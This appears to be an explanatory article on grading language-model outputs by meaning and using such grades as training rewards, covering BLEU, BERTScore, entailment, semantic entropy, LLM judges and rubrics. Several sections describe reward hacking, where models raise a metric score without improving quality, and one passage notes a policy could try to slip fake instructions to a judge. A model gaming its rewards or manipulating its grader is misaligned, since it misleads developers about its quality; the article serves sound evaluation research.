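# Semantic evaluation of language model outputs as a source of corrective feedback

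## What does it mean to check an output by its meaning?

Semantic evaluation is the grading of a language model's output by what the text means. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another, and it can give many different answers to the same prompt. Nobody can read thousands of answers every time a model changes, so researchers have built automatic graders that use rules, formulas or other models to score them. Developers can also feed the scores back to the model as corrections. The grader's mistakes then matter more than when the scores are only reported, because the model learns from them.

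### Words and meanings

In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) sort automatic graders by method. Some measure the overlap of words or characters, some measure the distance between numerical representations of content, and some prompt a large language model for a judgement. The first method is a lexical check, and the other two are semantic checks because they are meant to assess meaning. Many graders of either kind need a reference answer, which somebody has accepted as correct, to compare outputs with.

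Suppose the reference answer to a question is "The drug should not be taken with alcohol". One model answers "Avoid alcohol while on this medicine", which is right. Another answers "The drug should be taken with alcohol", which is wrong and dangerous. Word-overlap F1, a common lexical score, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

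| | "Avoid alcohol while on this medicine" | "The drug should be taken with alcohol" |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 6 | 7 |
| Words shared with the 8-word reference | 1 | 7 |
| Precision | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 7/7 = 1 |
| Recall | 1/8 = 0.125 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| F1 | 2/14 ≈ 0.14 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |

The word "not" carries the whole warning, and F1 counts it as one word in eight.

Matching longer runs of words does not solve the problem. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, computes precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies it by a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference. For the dangerous answer, the four precisions are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, with a geometric mean of about 0.59. The penalty for being one word short is exp(1 − 8/7), or about 0.87, so the BLEU score is about 0.52. The correct answer shares no two-word run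 with the reference, so it scores zero unless the software adds a small smoothing term. ROUGE, a 2004 family of metrics for summaries, puts more weight on recall. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

A semantic check tests whether the two sentences would mean the same thing to a patient. One method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content (BERTScore does this word by word). Another tests for entailment, which holds when one text being true makes the other true. A third uses a language model, called a judge, to decide whether the meanings match. Any of these methods could get the drug example wrong. Oliva and colleagues point out that embeddings can represent a sentence and its negation as similar, which is the error at issue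 here. The word "semantic" describes a check's aim, so whether the check succeeds still has to be tested. Lexical checks remain fast and need little computation, and they work well enough when an answer is short or has to match the reference closely.

Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, word-overlap F1 accepts the dangerous answer (a false positive) and rejects the correct paraphrase (a false negative). No other threshold would fix both errors, because the dangerous answer scores higher than the correct paraphrase.

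### From a grade to a correction

The model being corrected is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. After the policy answers a prompt, a grader returns a score or a written comment. Developers can sample ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, or put the comment back into the prompt and ask for a second draft. Neither method changes the model, so it can make the same mistake again. Developers can also use the feedback to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, which also affects its answers to prompts the grader never saw.

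Reinforcement learning is the usual way to update a model's weights using a score. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described an early version for text in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The language model is the policy, and each word it picks is an action. Once the answer is complete, the grader returns a single number, the reward, and the algorithm compares it with an estimate of the average reward. If the reward is higher than the estimate, the update makes each word in the answer more likely in that context; if it is lower, the update makes each word less likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the policy might write. Because the reward is one number for the whole answer, it doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

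If a policy in the drug example gives the right and wrong answers equally often, its average reward under word-overlap F1 is about 0.54. The dangerous answer scores 0.40 above that average and the correct one 0.40 below, so every update shifts probability towards telling patients to drink. With a grader that gives 1 for the right meaning and 0 for the wrong one, the same algorithm shifts probability towards the correct answer. The training reward is only a proxy for quality, and the policy improves to the extent that the proxy is good.

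### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

The first text rewards of this sort were lexical because reinforcement learning let developers train translation and summarisation systems directly on BLEU or ROUGE, the word-matching scores they already used to evaluate finished outputs. Before that, developers trained the systems to predict the next word of a human-written text, which did not directly optimise those scores. Standard methods could not optimise them because they need a measure that varies smoothly with the model's weights, and a count of matching words does not, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the score.

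Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained directly on the metrics. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on a headline-writing task, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation. But on the headline task, the model trained with ROUGE as its reward scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for ordinary next-word training. If the summaries had improved overall, one would expect both overlap metrics to rise.

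Training a system to score higher on BLEU did not improve its human ratings in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Refining an English–French system with BLEU as the reward raised its score from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters who compared translations of 500 sentences side by side gave it 4.46 before and 4.44 after. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice. But they doubted the method enough to leave it out of their experiments on production data.

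In summarisation, training a model to raise its ROUGE score has made its summaries worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 38.30 without reinforcement learning to 41.16 with it, the highest of their models on that dataset. Five raters scored each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary of a motor-racing story starts well but becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the more coherent summary from the model without reinforcement learning.

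This can happen because ROUGE rewards words that also occur in the reference but does not measure whether a sentence is complete or meaningful. Once a model has written the sentences it can write well, adding likely words in no order may still produce a few more matches, and nothing in the reward favors grammatical text. Paulus and colleagues repaired much of the harm by mixing the two kinds of training, with a combined loss of γ·L(reinforcement) + (1 − γ)·L(next word). They set γ at 0.9984, but the two losses differ in size, so this does not mean that next-word training contributed almost nothing. Readability rose to 7.04 and ROUGE-1 settled at 39.87. The next-word term kept the prose ordinary while the reward influenced the choice of content, but the reward still did not measure meaning.

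Other researchers changed the reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), a system trained with a reward learned from human ratings scored lower on ROUGE than a ROUGE-trained system, but people rated its summaries significantly higher. The test used only 20 documents and three raters. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other system's. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) added question answering to the reward, so a summary earned a higher reward if a program could use it to answer questions about the article. Training on ROUGE-L alone had raised ROUGE scores but lowered question-answering scores, while training on the combined reward raised all of these scores.

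BLEURT is a neural network that its developers tuned on human ratings of translations. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used it as the reward for retraining translation models on four language pairs. BLEURT scores rose for all four, while BLEU fell for three, by eight points for Japanese–English. Human raters compared translations for three of the four pairs. The retrained models won on coverage (how much of the meaning survives) in 23% of comparisons and lost in 17%. On adequacy (the relevance of the meaning), they won 24% and lost 22%, with mixed results across languages, and fluency came out even. The gain was modest, though real for coverage, and BLEU scores would not have shown it. Shu and colleagues also found quirks in BLEURT, which gave clearly different scores to two sentences that differed only in a basketball player's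 surname.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, credits this move to semantic metrics with a marked drop in reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without improving at what the reward is meant to measure. The move also set a pattern in which researchers validated a metric against human ratings before trying it as a reward. A reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers, does much the same job as a semantic metric.

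However, the case against overlap is weaker than it looked in 2017. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to BLEU as a reward for general instruction-following and got results close to those of a reward model. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the BLEU scores carried useful information. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute.

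Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success this time to stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms. References certainly matter. With five of them from various language models, BLEU picked the answer that people preferred 74.2% of the time, a few points short of two strong reward models. With a single reference from a very weak model, the figure was 60.9%, lower than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer. The starting model probably matters just as much. If the policy already writes fluent and mostly sensible text, its answers to one prompt differ mainly in facts and format, and overlap with a good reference tells them apart. BLEU still agreed poorly with human preferences in mathematics, where a correct expression can be written in many ways, and nothing in the method would stop it from preferring the wrong answer about alcohol.

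### Measuring a model and training on the measurement

A finished model doesn't change in response to a grader's scores. If the grader undervalues paraphrases, it probably does so for every system in the comparison, so the ranking may still be correct. Gehrmann distinguishes system-level accuracy (ranking whole systems correctly) from segment-level accuracy (ranking individual pairs of outputs correctly) and notes that a grader can have one without the other. Reinforcement learning needs segment-level accuracy, because each update depends on the scores of a few particular answers. It also needs those scores to differ, because the model learns nothing from a tie. When Shu and colleagues trained on a smoothed version of BLEU, the candidate translations of a sentence often tied.

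As a model's answers change during training, the grader's accuracy can change too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary supervised models. On summaries from a model trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Problems can also appear when the weights stay fixed. The researchers sampled many summaries and kept the one the grader scored highest. As they sampled more, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, when the grader was ROUGE than when it was a reward model.

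Grading errors also do more harm in training than in evaluation. An evaluator who knows that a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers can allow for it. In training, the wrongly accepted answers earn an above-average reward, so the policy produces more of them, and the 5% error rate soon no longer holds for its output. False negatives do less obvious harm by pushing the policy away from good answers in unfamiliar wording and towards the phrasing of the reference.

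Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann applies to both metrics and reward models, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* raises the same concern about ROUGE, whose flaws probably grow when it is used as both the reward and the test. Semantic graders have this problem too, so anyone who trains on a grader's scores needs other evidence that the model has improved. That evidence can come from human ratings or a held-out judge, a separate and usually stronger grader whose scores are never used in training.

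## How do automatic metrics compare the meaning of texts?

Researchers have built metrics that compare meaning rather than shared words, using the distance between embeddings, human ratings, entailment, or the agreement among several answers to one question. All of them catch errors that word overlap misses, but they vary a good deal in whether they would also catch a missing "not".

### Embedding similarity

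The correct paraphrase in the drug example scored almost nothing on word overlap. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by measuring how similar words are in meaning instead of counting only exact matches.

Their metric uses BERT, a 2018 language model that gives each word (strictly, each piece of a word) an embedding, or vector, that depends on the sentence around it. For example, "bank" gets different vectors next to "river" and "loan". The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.

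For each word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the answer, and the average of these best matches is the recall. The same search from the answer's side gives the precision. With reference words r₁ … rₘ and answer words a₁ … aₙ:

- Recall R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)
- Precision P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is close to word-overlap F1, except that a word can now earn part of a point for a near-synonym.

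BERTScore improves on BLEU most when scoring individual outputs, which is what feedback requires. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on human judgements from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition between translation systems. For whole Chinese–English systems, BERTScore's correlation with human judgement was 0.988, barely above BLEU's 0.978. For single translations, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a metric puts every pair in the same order as the raters and 0 if it does no better than chance. BERTScore reached 0.550 on German–English, against 0.415 for BLEU, and 0.264 on Chinese–English, against 0.178. Even so, a τ of 0.264 means that BERTScore orders only about 63 pairs in 100 as the raters did.

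In the drug example, only "not" has no counterpart in the dangerous answer. Suppose, using invented similarities, that the reference's other seven words match at 0.95, since losing "not" slightly alters their context, and that the best match for "not" is 0.6. Precision is then 0.95, recall is (7 × 0.95 + 0.6)/8 ≈ 0.91, and F1 is about 0.93, the same as with word overlap. Even if "not" resembled nothing in the answer, F1 would be about 0.89, because the score averages over all the words. The correct paraphrase scores higher than it did with word overlap, because "medicine" now counts as close to "drug", but its words would have to match at more than about 0.93 on average to outscore the dangerous answer.

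Comparing BERT's vectors may work less well for numbers. BERT learned its vectors by predicting hidden words from their context, and "5" and "50" both fit the gap in "take … mg daily". Their vectors are therefore probably similar, so an output that wrote "50" instead of "5" would get partial credit for a tenfold overdose, while an exact word match would give the wrong number none.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. This suits drug names and unusual numbers, but it gives less weight to "not" because the word is common. If "not" occurs in one in ten reference sentences and "alcohol" in one in a thousand, "alcohol" gets three times the weight.

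Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that differ by swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore's F1 fell from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on swapped ones, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. They call BERTScore's drop slight, and it is slight compared with BLEU's, but BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher nearly a third of the time, which makes it a poor guide to who did what to whom. A version of BERT trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.351 on the swapped ones, worse than chance. It scored 0.831 once its training included swapped pairs, so a metric can evidently learn the distinction but needs to be trained on examples of it.

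Scaling and the choice of formula both affect how these scores can be turned into verdicts. Raw scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divide by 1 − b. With b at 0.8, a raw 0.93 becomes 0.65. The order of the answers stays the same, so the dangerous answer still ranks first. Across twelve image-captioning systems, the correlation with one human measure was 0.89 for recall and only 0.32 for F1. Oliva and colleagues add that results vary with the embedding model, and that these metrics handle long texts poorly, where they lose the relations between sentences.

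### Metrics trained on human ratings

A metric might handle negation better if it learned from human ratings how much a missing "not" matters. BLEURT, which Sellam, Das and Parikh introduced in 2020, also starts from BERT, but BERT processes the reference and the answer together and a final layer predicts a single rating. Human ratings are scarce, so the developers first trained BLEURT on millions of sentence pairs generated automatically, for instance by dropping words from Wikipedia sentences or translating them into another language and back. The target scores for these pairs came from existing metrics and an entailment model. The developers then trained BLEURT on ratings from WMT to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the raters' scores.

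COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced the same year, also uses the source, the sentence being translated. It turns the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each (s, h and r). A small network then predicts the rating from h, r, the element-by-element products of h with s and with r, and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. The source matters because a reference is only one person's version. If the reference leaves out a detail, a translation that keeps it need not score lower. CometKiwi, a related metric from 2022, compares the translation with the source alone, so it can score translations that have no reference.

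Scores like these also serve as training rewards. For example, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing peer reviews that are close to expert reviews. The closeness score comes from another model, built to measure how well two texts match.

WMT also runs a yearly contest that ranks the metrics themselves by their agreement with human raters. The title of the 2022 report includes the advice "Stop using BLEU", on the grounds that neural metrics are better and more robust. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) cites both this report and the 2025 one, which has a more guarded subtitle: "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help". Gehrmann also says that metrics that don't use references have improved a great deal but still trail those that do.

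A metric trained on ratings of German and Chinese translations has learned little that helps it score Maasai. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) names English–Maasai and English–Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, as pairs on which learned metrics struggle. The WMT25 organisers combined several learned metrics with language-model judges, partly because some of the competing systems had been optimising for the metrics in use. But scores from different learned metrics often correlate highly, so agreement among several of them provides less independent evidence than their number suggests. The organisers left the final judgement to human evaluation.

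An older, smaller metric can compete with a large general-purpose model. In October 2025 Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters (weights), on a benchmark for reward models. Each item is a pair of translations, and the grader must pick the one that human evaluators rated higher. In earlier tests, models did almost perfectly on easy pairs and much worse on hard ones, where the human ratings were close. The benchmark's creators concluded that hard pairs needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. The table gives the percentage of hard pairs that each grader got right, where guessing would get 50.

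| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |

Gehrmann summarizes the results as showing that CometKiwi does about as well as the larger models, GPT-4o and Aya, on German and better on Chinese, but this holds only for translations out of English. CometKiwi is clearly ahead on English to Chinese and level with Aya on English to German. On Chinese to English it trails both larger models by at least 17 points, and its average over the four columns is 68, against 72 for GPT-4o and 71.5 for Aya. The larger models' advantage on English text may simply reflect how much English they were trained on.

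The result supports the narrower claim that a specialised metric with a small fraction of the parameters can be the best available grader for one language, though a developer would have to test it to find out. The exact figures may not hold for 2026's models, since GPT-4o and Aya Expanse both date from 2024.

Trained metrics learn to detect the errors that raters often noticed and penalised. A rare error with grave consequences, such as a wrong dose, may hardly have appeared in the ratings. Gehrmann also warns that these metrics are often poorly calibrated, so the same difference in score does not reliably mean the same difference in quality. Such a metric can still rank texts correctly, but it may mislead a training method that uses the size of the gap between two scores.

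### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Researchers call this task natural language inference and train models for it on large collections of sentence pairs labelled by people. If the drug reference is the premise, "The drug should be taken with alcohol" is a contradiction. An entailment model has to output that relation directly, whereas an embedding metric only produces a slightly lower average.

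Entailment models can still misjudge the relation between two texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that these models often treated shared words as a sign of entailment, so they tended to judge that "the doctor was paid by the actor" entails "the doctor paid the actor". Models can learn this shortcut from their training data, which gives them the same weakness as lexical checks.

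Entailment runs in one direction, which makes it useful for checking summaries. An article should entail its summary, but the summary need not entail the article, because it leaves things out. The check requires no reference summary, since the article is the premise.

*SEAHORSE* (2023) tested how well this works using a dataset of 96,645 summaries in six languages, written by eight models and by people. Raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether the article supported everything in it (attribution). *SEAHORSE* then trained mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the raters' answers. Its attribution scores correlated with the human ones at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no linear relation. An mT5 model trained only on general entailment data reached 0.43, and ROUGE-L, computed between summary and article, reached 0.13.

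In his second experiment, Gehrmann tested whether large models could match the trained metric with instructions alone. He gave six models the same guidance that the human raters had received. Their correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. Five of the six beat the entailment model, but none reached the trained metric's 0.59.

The trained metric's lead over the prompted models is less certain than it looks. Gehrmann had to leave out one of the source datasets and used 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries, while the trained metric's 0.59 matches the figure that *SEAHORSE* reports for its full test set, so the two were apparently scored on different examples. The prompted models also agreed with the recorded attribution rating in 70% to 74% of cases, about as often as two human raters of the same summary agreed with each other (73%). Part of the trained metric's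 lead may therefore come from having learned these particular raters' habits, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the annotations could explain some of it. He also found that two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than the human raters did. They seem to respond to the same features of the text, so a second such model adds little as a check on the first.

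Other research is mixed. Gehrmann cites Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model judges can outperform dedicated metrics in similar settings, and Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), who found low correlations between such judges and human ratings of summaries. He concludes that it is unclear whether the judges now match dedicated metrics. That seems right, and the answer probably depends on how closely the task resembles the metric's training data. The *SEAHORSE* metric beat an English entailment model on every summarisation set in TRUE, a separate benchmark for factual consistency, by 0.94 to 0.90 on one and 0.91 to 0.77 on another (using the same measure as for PAWS above). It scored slightly lower than the entailment model on two dialogue sets and clearly lower on a third. The entailment model also scored higher on PAWS, on which it had been trained, by 0.99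 to 0.82.

A developer without thousands of relevant ratings may therefore do better with an entailment model or a prompted judge, though a trained metric is still hard to outperform when those ratings are available.

Attribution, which measures whether the source article supports a summary, also has limits. If an article contains a factual error and the summary repeats it, the *SEAHORSE* guidelines require a "yes" on attribution. Summaries that copy from the article can also score well. PaLM with a single worked example in its prompt tended to copy, and in 14% of its summaries the opening fifth was identical to the article's beginning. It had the highest attribution rate of the dataset's nine sources of summaries, at 71%, but raters thought that only 57% of its summaries captured the main ideas. For human-written summaries, the rates were 54% and 68%. An attribution check doesn't detect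 omissions, so a summary that repeats one trivial sentence from the article would pass.

### Splitting a text into claims

A single verdict on a long text does not show which statements need correcting. If one statement in a biography is false, the source does not entail the biography, and the verdict is the same as if every statement were false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore grades each statement separately. A language model breaks the text into short claims that each contain one fact. For each claim, a search retrieves passages from a trusted source (Wikipedia in the paper), and a model decides whether they support the claim. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

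The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, and died in Paris in 1934" splits into five claims: her place and year of birth, her prizes, and her place and year of death. She died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, not Paris, so four of the five claims are right and the score is 0.8. More usefully, the method shows which claim is wrong, so a model revising the sentence can leave the other four unchanged.

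The result depends on every step. If the splitting model writes "She died in Paris" and drops the name, the search may retrieve the wrong person. If Wikipedia lacks a true fact, the claim counts as unsupported. Such false negatives will be most common for obscure subjects. All claims count equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. Individually true claims can also mislead together, for instance by implying that one event caused another.

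The score is also a kind of precision, so it ignores what the text leaves out. Adding five true but trivial statements about Curie would raise it from 4/5 to 9/10 without fixing anything. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a reader would want, capped at 1. If K is 10, the original sentence has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, which combine to an F1 of about 0.53. This penalizes a thin answer fairly, but K is only a quantity, so the padded version scores 0.9 on both terms. The method discards irrelevant claims, but trivial facts about Curie would presumably count as relevant to a question about her.

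### Semantic entropy

All the methods so far compare the answer with a reference, a source sentence, an article or an encyclopedia. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead compare a model's answers to the same question with one another. A model with no firm basis for an answer will often give a different one each time, so widely varying answers are a warning sign.

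Counting different strings would not measure this spread, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three strings with one meaning. The method therefore groups answers by meaning before it counts them:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of each existing cluster, and add it to a cluster if each of the two entails the other. If none fits, start a new cluster. The entailment model sees the question along with the answers, since the bare word "Canberra" entails nothing.
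3. Estimate the probability p of each cluster, either by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it or, more simply, by taking the cluster's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, over the clusters.

Requiring entailment in both directions is stricter than the one-way test for summaries. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not entail the founding date, so a literal entailment model would classify the two as different in meaning.

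Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into clusters of seven, two and one.

| Cluster | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.802 |

The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers were worded differently, entropy over strings would also be about 2.30, however similar their meanings.

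Somebody has to choose the entropy threshold above which an answer counts as unreliable. Entropy also does not track exactly how far the top answer leads. Ten answers that split five and five have an entropy of only 0.69, although the top two answers are closer than in the table. The clustering can also fail. If the entailment model treats "1867" and "1876" as equivalent, the clustering merges them and hides the disagreement.

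To apply the method to longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into factual claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions several times. A claim is suspect if the new answers vary widely in meaning.

Semantic entropy can wrongly flag a question that has many right answers. If a model is asked to name a French city, ten correct replies may form ten clusters. The opposite error is more serious for anyone who wants to correct a model. Suppose a model has learned the false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer with a probability of 0.98. Ten samples will all agree about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the wrong answer will then pass with an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Drawing more samples would occasionally produce a different answer, but about 98% of the answers would still be Sydney. Farquhar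 and colleagues therefore limit their claim to errors that are arbitrary and change from one sample to the next.

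## How does a language model grade an answer?

Semantic entropy misses false beliefs that a model repeats consistently, and catching them requires information from outside the model's own answers. A judge can draw on its own knowledge, and developers can give it a reference answer or a list of criteria. Its instructions are ordinary text, so developers can rewrite them to have it check for something new, whereas BLEURT or an entailment model would need more training.

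### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a prompt template for grading. According to *Model Grading*, a page of the tool's documentation, the template has slots for the question, the model's answer, a criterion and the grading instructions. The criterion can be a reference answer or a requirement, such as naming Paris as the capital of France. Under the default instructions, the judge should reason first and then give a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Developers can also allow partial credit, which counts as 0.5.

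A short search pattern then extracts the last grade in the judge's text, because the judge may mention other grades while reasoning or repeat one from the answer. The template also marks the start and end of each field with a random string. Inspect generates this string after the policy has written its answer, so the policy cannot include a convincing fake marker followed by instructions to the judge. If the search finds no grade, Inspect leaves the answer unscored. This avoids penalising the policy for the judge's failure, but if the judge fails more often on long or strange answers, the average will underrepresent them.

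Developers can use a panel of judges instead of one. In Inspect, a grade wins by default only if more than half of the panel returns it. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* lists other rules, such as taking the most common grade or keeping every judge's grade separately. If developers don't name a judge, Inspect uses the model under evaluation to grade its own answers. Judges usually run with some randomness in their word choice, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it.

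### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked judges for a whole number from 0 to 9. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible digit, and those probabilities hold more information than the digit it ends up writing. The expected score uses all of them:

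s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible score and p(x) is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 5.8. The second is lower because it includes the substantial probability of a 4.

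*TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the loss of this information as a main reason why judges' scores and comparisons contradict each other. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the distribution gave more accurate judgements than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The evaluation method G-Eval also uses the mean, on a scale of 1 to 5, after the judge has written out the steps it will follow (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Mean scores are especially useful in training, because whole-number scores often tie. Calculating them requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

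A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V), where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the answers, C is an optional explanation and V is the verdict. The paper calls pairwise judging the dominant format and cites evidence that it is often less noisy than pointwise scoring and closer to human preferences. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so researchers often report consistent accuracy, which credits a judge only if it picks the right answer in both orders. Random guessing gets 50% on ordinary accuracy but only 25% on consistent accuracy.

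Pairwise judging takes a lot of compute in training. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, a pointwise judge needs eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Liu and colleagues mainly used pointwise scores for this reason. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since the better of two dangerous replies still wins.

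Either format can include a reference answer. The judge then only has to decide whether two texts agree, not solve the problem itself. For the medicine question, it would need to recognize that "Avoid alcohol while on this medicine" means the same as the longer reference. The verdict then depends on the reference being right, and a good answer that the reference's writer never considered may fail.

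### Rubrics

Many questions have no single reference answer. A good reply to a worried patient has to contain several things and avoid others, and two good replies may look quite different. A rubric lists these requirements for one prompt or task and gives each a weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something harmful. The judge marks each as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

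R = (weight of positive criteria met + absolute weight of negative criteria avoided) / total absolute weight

Suppose a patient asks whether drinking is safe with a certain medicine. This invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to drink | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Describes the symptoms that drinking could cause | 3 | Not met | 0 |
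| Suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Invents a safe amount of alcohol | −4 | Avoided | 4 |
| Total | 14 (absolute) | | 11 |

The score is 11/14, or about 0.79.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses a different formula. It adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total positive weight. The same reply scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it had also invented a safe amount, it would score 0.3 on HealthBench's formula and 0.5 on the other. An empty reply scores 0 on HealthBench's, but on the other it scores 4/14, or about 0.29, for avoiding the harmful behaviour.

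The choice of formula affects reported averages more than training. For any one prompt, both scores increase linearly with points earned minus penalties, so they rank answers identically. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the remaining difference between the formulas. Clipping can change the ranking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits each answer's score to between 0 and 1, so all answers whose penalties outweigh their points tie at 0, and the policy can't learn which of them is least bad.

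Adding up points also lets a reply make up for a serious failure with points from other criteria. A reply that meets every requirement except telling the patient not to drink scores 9/14, or about 0.64. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes two other ways to combine criteria. One gives credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets every criterion in the group, and the other asks the judge for one score after it has read the whole checklist.

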